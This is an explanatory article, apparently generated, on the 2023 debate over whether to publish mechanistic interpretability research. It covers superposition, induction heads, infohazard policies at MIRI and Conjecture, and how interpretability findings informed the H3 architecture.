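# The 2023 debate over whether to publish AI interpretability research

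## What interpretability research produces and why publishing it could matter

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. Most people who do it hope to make AI systems safer. In 2023 a number of them argued in public about whether to keep publishing their results. Some feared that a good explanation of how a network works would help others build a more powerful one, and they wanted successful work to stay within trusted groups. Others thought secrecy would slow safety research more than it slowed the AI industry.

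### How a transformer works

Most of these networks were transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models. A language model estimates what comes next in a text. It receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to every vector, and after the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

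A layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the model computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. To determine how much token $i$ draws on an earlier token $j$, the model takes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, then rescales the scores into weights that add up to one. Token $i$ then receives the weighted average of the values. In "Mary put down the cup because she was tired", attention can carry information about Mary to the position of "she" in this way. A layer does this several times in parallel, and each copy is called an attention head. The second part of the layer is a small network that works on each token separately, and its units are called neurons.

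Attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Engineers have long looked for substitutes that need less computation.

An AI model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts the model's weights, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. No programmer writes the behaviour, so developers can read every weight in the finished model and still not know how it works.

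### Features, circuits and superposition

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes the field's goal as reverse engineering such a model, ideally until its computation is as explicit as pseudocode. Researchers first look for features, which the review defines as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent ones. A feature might represent French text or a wheel in a picture.

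A circuit is a group of such parts and the connections through which they carry out a step of the computation. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), an overview by the London AI safety company Conjecture, describes a typical claim about a circuit, in which neuron X activates and its connection to neuron Y through weight Z makes Y activate too. Researchers can test this causal claim by switching X off and running the model again. Biologists can seldom intervene so precisely in a brain, so Conjecture's team argued that interpretability researchers should meet higher standards of evidence than biologists do. The induction head, one of the best-known parts that researchers have found in transformers, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

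All this is much harder because a neuron often doesn't stand for just one feature. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can give each feature one of these directions, spread over many neurons. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, but this interference is low when few features are active at a time.

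Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied the effect in 2022 in a very small network. It compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises the rebuilding errors $\sum_i a_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. When features are rarely active, the network packs more of them into $h$ than $h$ has dimensions, and ReLU removes some of the interference.

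A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this packing. It is an auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's internal activity. It turns each internal vector $h$ into a much longer list $f$, in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few entries at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Each entry of $f$ corresponds to one direction in the original model, and the hope is that each direction is a feature a person can name. The rebuilt vector never matches exactly, which is among the limits of the method that Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss.

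At the end of 2022 this was still largely a plan. Conjecture's overview lists it beside two alternatives: training models that have no superposition in the first place, and combining the two approaches. Success would produce a complete list of a model's features, which an inspector could in principle use to check that none of them breaks a given rule.

### Why understanding serves two purposes

Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it lends itself to both helpful and harmful purposes, and interpretability research may well fit that description. If researchers can see which circuit a model uses for arithmetic, they can check whether it will fail on large numbers, and a developer can use the same finding to repair the circuit and sell a better model. In 2022, Conjecture's team described almost exactly this possibility, in which capabilities researchers study faulty circuits in their models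 and fix them.

In AI research, "capabilities" refers both to what AI systems can do and to research that enables them to do more or do it more cheaply. "Alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used the term "capabilities externality" for cases where safety research unintentionally helps make AI systems more powerful. For example, a model can become more truthful by knowing more, by matching its confidence to its accuracy, or by being more honest. Knowing more makes it better at nearly everything, so they advised safety researchers to concentrate on the other two.

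Hendrycks and Mazeika did not regard capabilities as bad in themselves, but they wanted safety research to improve safety more than ordinary progress would have anyway. They proposed to check this by measuring how much a new method changes a safety score and how much it changes ordinary performance. In image classifiers, for instance, detection of abnormal inputs tends to improve as accuracy does, yet they found it possible to improve detection with little change in accuracy.

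This test is hard to apply to interpretability. An explanation of how attention works has no accuracy score, and its effect on capabilities depends on how readers use it, possibly years later and at companies the researcher has never dealt with. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) thought it likely that the two kinds of usefulness grow together, because better tools yield better insights for everyone. They also pointed out that most past advances in capabilities came from high-level insight and trial and error, and relied little on a detailed understanding of networks. The engine comparison therefore shows how the harm could come about, but not how large it would be.

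### What there is to publish

Interpretability teams can publish several kinds of results. Some are findings about one network. Conjecture's overview, for example, cites 2022 work by Meng and colleagues, who located the parts of a language model that store factual associations and could then remove a piece of knowledge without badly damaging the rest. Others are general theories of how networks learn or represent things, such as Anthropic's account of superposition. If that account is right, it applies even to networks that nobody has built yet.

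Interpretability research also produces tools, datasets and trained weights. Standard machine-learning software runs models efficiently but does little to expose their internals, so in 2022 the researcher Neel Nanda was developing a library, EasyTransformer, to do that. Conjecture's team wanted interpretability researchers to have a shared set of open models to study, as biologists have the fruit fly. The models would come in several sizes, with copies trained from different random starting points and snapshots saved during training, so that one group could repeat another's experiments.

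The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. People in the publication debate shortened the term to "infohazard" and used it mainly for information that could speed up the development of powerful AI. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. He also describes attention hazards, which come from drawing attention to information that is already public.

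These distinctions matter for interpretability. A laboratory can deal with a data hazard by publishing a paper without the weights or code. With a general theory, there may be nothing to hold back, since one sentence in the abstract can be enough for a competent engineer. Findings about one network fall in between. Knowing where one model stores a fact is of little use to anyone training a different one, but the discovery that models store facts in identifiable places might help them. Secrecy also carries an attention hazard because, as Bostrom warned, a clumsy attempt to hide an idea can draw attention to its value.

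### Why the order of discoveries matters

If a paper helps both sides, whether to publish it depends on how much it helps each. The usual framework for thinking about this is differential technological development, a term from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and so perhaps their order. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He counted developments that helped offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless they came from countries one trusts.

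On this view, a paper that brings powerful AI forward by a month could still be worth publishing if it also brings forward the means of checking such AI by a year, but not if the two figures are reversed. Nobody in 2022 had a good way to estimate either effect, and much of the later disagreement came from different guesses about them.

When Bostrom applied his idea of differential technological development in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, arguing that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help with other risks. The people who worried about publication in 2023 used the same framework but wanted more time before superintelligence arrived. In their academic treatment of the concept, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues remarked that it had been widely discussed, but within a limited community. Much of that community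 talked on the same websites where interpretability researchers posted their work.

### Who did the research, and where it appeared

In November 2022 Conjecture counted five organisations working on mechanistic interpretability, along with many academics and independent researchers. The five were Conjecture itself, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were also building some of the most powerful models in the world. If their interpretability teams had kept a result internal, colleagues working on capabilities would still have had access to it.

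Most of the research took place outside universities, which is unusual for a science, and Conjecture's team noted that this had both good and bad consequences for publishing norms. Independent researchers were joining quickly with the help of free guides and reading lists. The overview advises caution in publicly discussing questions of deep learning theory, because the answers might improve capabilities, but it ends by praising the field's openness as important for keeping up the pace.

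Anthropic published long illustrated interpretability papers on a website of its own. Other groups used arXiv, the server where computer scientists post papers before or instead of formal review, and some work went to machine-learning conferences. Researchers also posted much of their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where most of the 2023 debate took place.

LessWrong is an online forum whose stated purpose is to improve human reasoning and decision-making. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had long written about the dangers of advanced AI, founded it in March 2009, according to a history on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. His essays were the site's first material, and AI has been one of its main subjects since.

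The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a narrower venue for research than LessWrong, which the same team runs. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), a post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the team wrote that it had tried to balance discussion among specialists with a public discussion that newcomers could join. By August 2021, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts, and between 50 and 100 members could post without review. Everyone else could submit a post for review or write on LessWrong, where a member might promote the post to the Alignment Forum. Anyone could read the Alignment Forum's posts, all of which also went up automatically on LessWrong.

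## Publication rules in AI safety before 2023

Some of the people who used these forums had already made rules about what not to post there. Between 2018 and 2022, a research institute stopped publishing most of its results, a leading interpretability researcher explained why he published anyway, and a company wrote a secrecy policy under which deliberate leakers could be fired. Much of the 2023 debate covered the same issues.

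### MIRI keeps its results private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted the most restrictive publication policy. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares, who ran the institute, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

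MIRI's researchers worked on theory rather than concentrating on neural networks. They were looking for a new foundation for AI that people could understand and align more easily than networks that learn by trial and correction. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now handle.

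Soares worried that nobody can tell in advance where such an insight will lead, and he compared two cases. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so that rounding errors cannot grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want everyone to have a theory of alignment like that. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. A theory of alignment that resembled probability theory might open new lines of capabilities research, perhaps five or ten years later, so Soares wanted to be slow to release anything. He granted that the danger would be smaller if powerful AI was already close, because theory would have little time to influence its development, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case.

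Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose side effects they hadn't yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that the discussions were private. Under the new policy, they could explore an idea first and worry about its side effects before publishing it. Soares also expected to save time on writing for outsiders, who he thought were getting little from MIRI's half-finished theories. He compared these theories to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

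Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism from outside, and raise money from donors who couldn't see the work. MIRI would also no longer speed up other people's research by sharing insights as they came, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing outsiders' research, but he expected MIRI to feel the full effect of the other drawbacks. Even so, he predicted that MIRI's research would go faster overall.

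The evidence for that prediction was mostly what researchers reported about their own thinking at the retreats. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the prediction later, because they would need to see the results. In April 2023, Soares argued that successful interpretability research should also be kept private.

### Olah's reasons for publishing

A year after MIRI's announcement, Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described a very different attitude to publishing. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Chris Olah then led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team, and had founded *Distill*, a journal where interpretability researchers could publish. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation, but Olah commented that it was pretty accurate.

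Olah hoped developers would use interpretability to inspect a model before release, and would start over if it had learned something dangerous. He also hoped it would change how people build AI. Machine-learning researchers mostly tried many techniques and kept whatever scored best. If they understood why their models worked, they could design them deliberately and would know more about how the models might fail.

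This second hope raises the objection that interpretability speeds up capabilities. Hubinger, answering on Olah's behalf, said it probably does. The main question for Olah was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which software tries many network designs and keeps the best. If it could, AI would advance faster, but the field would also move to a way of working that made alignment easier. Otherwise, interpretability would not speed up AI in this way and would still be useful for inspecting models. Olah was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed the harms.

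The bet depends on the benefit and the harm arriving together. A commenter called Raemon suggested that they might not, because opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, while partly understood ones might produce it without being reliable enough to align. Hubinger thought this unlikely, since evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and opaque AI methods were already powerful. But he allowed that blind search might be much harder than using partly understood methods. In that case, partial understanding could still make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

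Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, distinguished two kinds of understanding. He thought that understanding the weights and activity of a particular trained model was great for safety, but that understanding why an architecture or training method works well did a lot for capabilities and not much for safety.

Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of understanding to produce the second. A researcher learns little more from an ordinary experiment than whether a model's error went up or down, and might learn far more by looking inside the model. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, his team had found a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curves. Someone who wanted a model to recognize such shapes better might add neurons there. But Olah added that other people had meanwhile got much better results by simply adding layers and trying a dozen other changes.

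Olah had also interviewed respected machine-learning researchers about what would make them care about interpretability. Nearly all wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that once interpretability could do this, the field would grow much faster and would also start to advance AI capabilities.

In 2019 he thought interpretability was still some way from accelerating capabilities. His best candidate for a capabilities success was work on removing checkerboard patterns from generated images, and even that had mostly made models do what their makers intended. He wrote that if interpretability had already been accelerating capabilities, he would have been a bit more cautious about his argument for openness.

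### Choosing safer projects, or counting on obscurity

Dan Hendrycks thought researchers should deal with the problem earlier, when they choose what to work on. In the 2022 paper that proposed measuring capabilities externalities, he and Mantas Mazeika included a questionnaire to accompany research papers. Authors would explain how their work improved safety more than capabilities, describe one way it might hasten dangerous AI, and tick a box if it helped with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency.

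One of their worked examples was adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to fool it. This makes the network harder to fool, but also less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train, so the method looked safe to develop. They still noted an exception, because other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models.

In a series on the EA Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author applied the same thinking to research areas in turn. They expected that work on making AI systems averse to gaining power would, if anything, make those systems less capable. Lie detection was less clear-cut, because a tool that uncovers information a model has but leaves out of its answers could also help developers bring out more advanced abilities. The same worry applies to much interpretability research.

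They recommended choosing research with few side effects, but did not recommend secrecy. They conceded that improving safety could hasten deployment, because customers like safe products, and that talk of catastrophic risk might attract investment to AI, but they did not think either was a reason to restrict safety work to a select few. They also rejected the idea that safety researchers had to advance capabilities to have something to study, because plenty of other people were already doing so.

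John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who worked on theory, argued in a 2022 LessWrong post that most of his colleagues could worry less about publishing because by default nobody cares. Hardly anyone reads most theoretical papers, and turning a theory into working software takes months and often needs further insights. Engineers know this and ignore most theory until someone shows them that it works.

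Wentworth thought theorists could publish most things, as long as they avoided impressive demonstrations and had no large following outside alignment. If a result would directly and immediately improve capabilities, he would not publish it and might not tell anyone. He thought protection against spies was necessary only where a result could bring very large gains at once and a capable adversary was likely to be looking. He also noted that people who rely on obscurity have to stay obscure, because if they later became successful, readers would go back to their old work.

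Commenters found other weaknesses. Byrnes was less concerned about ordinary engineers than about a few pioneers working on the next big idea. He compared them to someone trying to build the first rocket while everyone else was building faster trains, who would ignore the railway news and go through obscure papers on heat-resistant tiles. Wentworth agreed that obscurity was a weaker defence against such people. Another commenter observed that research nobody notices can't do much for alignment either.

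A third objection was that by the time researchers see that a line of work is dangerous, they may have published 95% of it, and anyone could supply the rest. Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% of the insights behind an invention would shorten the time until someone else built it by perhaps 10%, and that publishing everything without a flashy demonstration might shorten it by 20%. He had no data for either number, and readers with different guesses could reasonably favor the opposite policy.

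Wentworth's defence applies poorly to interpretability. Some of the field's best-known researchers worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, where engineers were unlikely to overlook them, and their papers included many demonstrations on working networks. Wentworth himself thought that interpretability tools, unlike most alignment theory, would have to reach many people to be useful.

### Conjecture's infohazard policy

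In July 2022, Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which set rules for employees who discovered ways of making AI more capable while studying alignment. The company expected some employees to make such discoveries and wanted to decide beforehand what they should do. It made the policy public so that others could hold the company to it, adopt something similar and suggest improvements.

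Conjecture's rules covered only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, not facts that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture listed five examples of what staff should presume to be hazardous. Three were code that trains networks faster, a new technique for doing so, and a specific new theory that leads to such techniques. The other two concerned techniques already in the literature. Staff were not to let outsiders know that Conjecture had used one to train networks faster, or even that it was interested in using one. In Bostrom's terms, these last two are attention hazards, because the only secret is that someone competent thinks the idea is worth trying.

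Conjecture sorted its projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before the project moves down a row |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every member of the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of listed groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood Research | Every member of the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

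Ideas are hard to track, so Conjecture preferred to assign a secrecy level to a whole project or code repository. Every secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about the project and which details they could share more widely. Conjecture admitted that this document was a small security risk. The company asked staff to discuss such projects aloud where possible and to write little down.

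Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was its "infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything. Three colleagues were in line to replace him. Anyone could ask Leahy to make a new project secret, and he had to accept unless he could show that the case was complicated. The company wanted any technical or conceptual project that might conceivably advance capabilities to start out secret.

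To share a secret with someone new, a member first spoke to the project's leader and then told all the other members, who could object. Leahy settled objections and could veto a newcomer whom everyone else had accepted. Publication required the approval of people outside the company. Conjecture was considering Hubinger, Wentworth, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for this role but had not yet confirmed anyone. Staff could make a public project secret again only if it was especially sensitive, and they had to avoid drawing attention to it.

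Conjecture would immediately fire anyone who deliberately broke the rules, including senior managers. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and if he was the suspect, the next person in line would decide. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, particularly in the first months, because it wanted people to report them quickly. It designed the policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left defence against spies to other rules. It also warned staff not to brag to romantic partners and reminded them that a shared Google document preserves deleted text.

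#### How likely a group is to keep a secret

Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. Suppose each person keeps all of the company's secrets with probability $p$. If $n$ people know them, the probability that nobody leaks is

$$P(\text{no leak}) = p^n$$

The chance that all 30 people keep a secret is 74% if each person has a 99% chance of keeping it, 21% if each has a 95% chance, and 4% if each has a 90% chance. Conjecture concluded that secrets would leak if it shared them with the whole company. That follows if each person's chance is 95% or 90%, but at 99% the secrets would probably be safe.

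Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that one person's lapse has no bearing on anyone else's. Colleagues who have the same training, the same habits and the same chat software will tend to succeed or fail together, and then the chance of no leak at all is higher than the formula gives. Without any assumption about independence, one can only say that

$$1 - n(1-p) \;\le\; P(\text{no leak}) \;\le\; p$$

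or zero, if the left-hand side is negative. The lower limit applies when no two people ever slip up in the same circumstances, so that their risks simply add up. The upper limit applies when everyone slips up together. For 30 people at 99%, the answer lies somewhere between 70% and 99%. At 95% it could be anything from zero to 95%.

Conjecture used the percentages as illustrations and had not measured how well its staff kept secrets. It also noted that secrets become harder to keep as they get older and more numerous, so no one's $p$ is fixed. The argument for short lists still holds, because under the original formula, five people who are each 95% likely to keep their secrets have a 77% chance of all doing so, compared with 21% for thirty people.

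#### Objections and the contrast with EleutherAI

The longest critical comment on the forum copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. They disliked making a secret project private by consensus and wanted one person to own the decision. They warned that outside review would take months instead of days unless reviewers promised to answer by a deadline. They also worried that if Leahy, the chief executive, were the only person who knew every secret, he would have nobody with whom to discuss the company's whole strategy, so they wanted at least two people to know everything. Because research teams would often be waiting for the coordinator, the commenter said he should answer simple questions about sharing on the same day and requests to add a collaborator within two days.

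Another person noted that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because all of them have to agree. The company calculated that if each of ten members independently favours release with probability 90%, all ten will favour it only about 35% of the time.

*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), a LessWrong post from that September by a user called porby, complains more generally that policies like Conjecture's were mainly about containing information. Porby knew of no system that helped researchers at different organisations share it safely. Researchers passed Google documents around among friends, but it was hard to include people they didn't know. Conjecture had hoped that matching policies would let organisations trust one another, but a newcomer without the right friends would still be left out.

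The policy was also a departure for Leahy. He had helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that did much of its work in public chat channels and released its language models for anyone to download and study. These releases helped independent interpretability researchers, who could not look inside the largest models of companies such as OpenAI, but anyone who wanted to build a more powerful model could use them too. Conjecture said that alignment needed organisations that could direct people and resources in a trustworthy way, and that this was a major reason its founders started a company instead of just giving EleutherAI more computing power. Conjecture's staff were to treat EleutherAI's public channels like LessWrong and post only information that the whole world could have.

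Conjecture still valued openness. In its rules, it described 99% of ideas as "brain food", valuable only when people share them. In November 2022, its interpretability team published a survey of the field after consulting researchers at other organisations. Conjecture also urged caution about both deep learning theory and experimental findings in interpretability, and it did not want the field to reward theory that helped capabilities without a worthwhile gain in safety.

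Two of the risks the team listed had little to do with how good the models were. If interpretability made AI seem trustworthy, armed forces and others who had avoided deep learning might start to use it. Companies might also cite weak interpretability results to make dangerous models look safe. Keeping findings secret would do little to prevent such overselling and might make it harder for outsiders to expose. The team still ended its survey by praising the field's openness.

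## Winter 2022–23: two new architectures credit interpretability, and Anthropic is asked about it

In 2019 Chris Olah could name little interpretability research that had made AI more capable. A clearer candidate for such research emerged in December 2022, when a team based mainly at Stanford University described H3, a substitute for attention that needs less computation, and said that Anthropic's research on induction heads had helped them design it. Some of the same people followed it with Hyena in February 2023. AI safety researchers expressed concern about H3 on Twitter, and Lawrence Chan later recalled that their concern helped prompt the essay on publication he wrote with Marius Hobbhahn that April.

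### How an induction head works

After reading "red fox saw red", a reader might guess "fox" as the next word, because "fox" followed "red" the first time. If each word is one token, a transformer can make the same guess with two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so the vector at "fox" records that the previous token was "red". The head in the later layer uses this information. At the final "red", its query matches the key of any token that came straight after a "red". Only "fox" did, so nearly all the attention weight goes there, and the head raises the probability that the model will predict "fox".

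The later head is the induction head, and it can't work without the earlier one. In a single-layer transformer, a token's key normally depends only on the token itself and its position, so nothing marks "fox" as the word that followed "red".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule works for any A and B, so the Anthropic team looked for induction heads in larger models using repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model could not have memorised. The team counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made the model more likely to predict that token.

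### Induction heads and in-context learning

Anthropic's researchers had already described induction heads in two-layer models. In the 2022 paper, they proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, which lets a user teach it a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt.

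The team measured this ability by comparing the model's average loss at the 50th token of a text with that at the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it should be lower at the 500th token if the model uses its context well.

They examined 34 transformers at many points during training. In models with more than one layer, the difference between the two losses rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a typical token, the model assigns the right answer about one and a half times as much probability. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the model's overall loss curve. The one-layer model formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

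The team also looked at how the models' predictions changed on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. The models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would cause both changes.

Two heads could appear at the same time as an ability without causing it, so the researchers intervened. In one experiment they changed how attention computes keys, mixing each token's key with the key of the token before it:

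$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between zero and one. The mixture gives "fox" a key that partly reflects "red", so no separate head has to copy that information. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. In another experiment, the researchers switched off individual heads in trained models and found that induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models.

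The evidence for large models was weaker. The team had not switched off heads in its largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that some other change, such as learning to combine layers in general, might have produced induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the causal test to somewhat larger models, switching off every induction head in three models predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, or learned weights, fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little or no effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues worked out how the heads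 form in a simplified transformer, where the training time they need grows with the square of the input length.

Olsson and colleagues wanted to understand in-context learning partly because it makes a model's behaviour after a long text hard to predict. Their finding was also relevant to anyone trying to replace attention. If much of the benefit of comparing every pair of tokens comes from a simple lookup, a mechanism that performs the lookup with less computation might do nearly as well.

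### The cost of attention

The number of comparisons attention makes is proportional to $n^2$, where $n$ is the length of the text in tokens. H3 and Hyena were designed to bring the amount of computation closer to $n \log n$. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the difference looks like this:

| Length $n$ | $n^2$ | $n \log_2 n$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | about 100 |
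| 64,000 tokens | 4,096,000,000 | about 1,020,000 | about 4,000 |

Making the text 64 times longer multiplies the first step count by 4,096 and the second by only about 103. The ratios in the last column are not predictions of real speed, because a step of one method may take much longer than a step of the other. Attention is also only part of a transformer's work, and a smaller part on short texts.

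The Stanford team started from state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. In its basic form, such a model computes

$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i, \qquad y_i = Cx_i + Du_i$$

where $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $x_i$ is the state and $y_i$ is the output. The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ come from training. To produce another token, the model needs only its current state and can ignore the rest of the text. During training, when the whole text is available, a method called the fast Fourier transform computes all the outputs together in about $n \log n$ steps.

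State-space models had done well on audio and other long signals but worse than transformers on language. The equations suggest why. If one starts from an empty state and leaves out the $D$ term, they give

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} CA^{i-j}B\,u_j$$

so the weight on an earlier token depends on how far back it is and not on which token it is. With attention, the weight depends on the tokens themselves. A model that must find the last "red" needs some way to do the same, because the distance changes from one text to the next.

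### H3's test tasks

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to find out what state-space models lacked. In the induction task, a special marker appears within a string of random letters and again at the end. The model has to produce the letter that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the string consists of key-value pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by one of the keys. If that key is "a", the answer is "2". The pairs change from string to string, so the model can't store the answers in its weights and has to look them up in the string.

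The team trained small two-layer models on both tasks, comparing attention with S4D, a standard state-space model, and with gated state spaces (GSS), a design other researchers had adapted to language. The table also includes the perplexity of larger, 12-layer models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

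| Design | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

The 86% score on associative recall came from a test with short strings. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2023) reported harder tests in *H3*, a plain-language account of the work. When the team doubled the length of the strings and the number of symbols, S4D got only 20% right and GSS 27%, while attention stayed at 100%.

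Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs, unlike attention, could not compare tokens at different places in the text or reliably remember a token based on what had come just before it.

### How the H3 layer looks up a token

H3 computes three signals from its input, named $Q$, $K$ and $V$ after the query, key and value in attention. It then combines them with two state-space models and two multiplications:

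$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the simplest case, the shift model delays its input by one token. The diagonal model is the memory and can keep a running total of its inputs.

For example, when the layer processes "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", one part of the layer handles the key "a".

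1. At the first "a", $K$ becomes nonzero. The shift model delays that signal by one position, so it arrives at "2".
2. The layer multiplies the delayed signal by $V$, which represents the current token. At "2" the product is a representation of "2". Everywhere else in the string the delayed signal is zero, so no other token gets through.
3. The memory adds the "2" to its state and keeps it while the layer reads the remaining pairs.
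4. At the final "a", $Q$ becomes nonzero. The layer multiplies it by what is in the memory and outputs "2".

Fu and colleagues wrote out weights that make the layer do this for a small language of four keys and four values, with a separate copy of the mechanism for each key. A single H3 layer can do a lookup that takes a standard transformer two layers. The shift gives each token information about what preceded it, as the earlier attention head does in a transformer. It also resembles the mixed keys in Anthropic's experiment, but this doesn't show that Fu and colleagues got the idea there.

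The shift was the important addition, because GSS already multiplied signals together but had no reliable way to line up a token with the one before it. H3 uses less computation than attention, but it has to fit any information that may be needed later into a state of fixed size, whereas attention can go back to any earlier token.

### H3's results

H3 alone came within 0.4 of the transformer's perplexity on web text, while GSS was 3.4 behind. Fu and colleagues then put two ordinary attention layers back into the 12-layer model, and this hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0.

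Adding two attention layers helped GSS even more than it helped H3, cutting its perplexity from 24.0 to 19.8. That was better than the transformer's and only 0.2 higher than the H3 hybrid's. The diagnosis based on induction heads therefore greatly improved models with no attention but did rather little for the hybrids, which the team went on to scale up.

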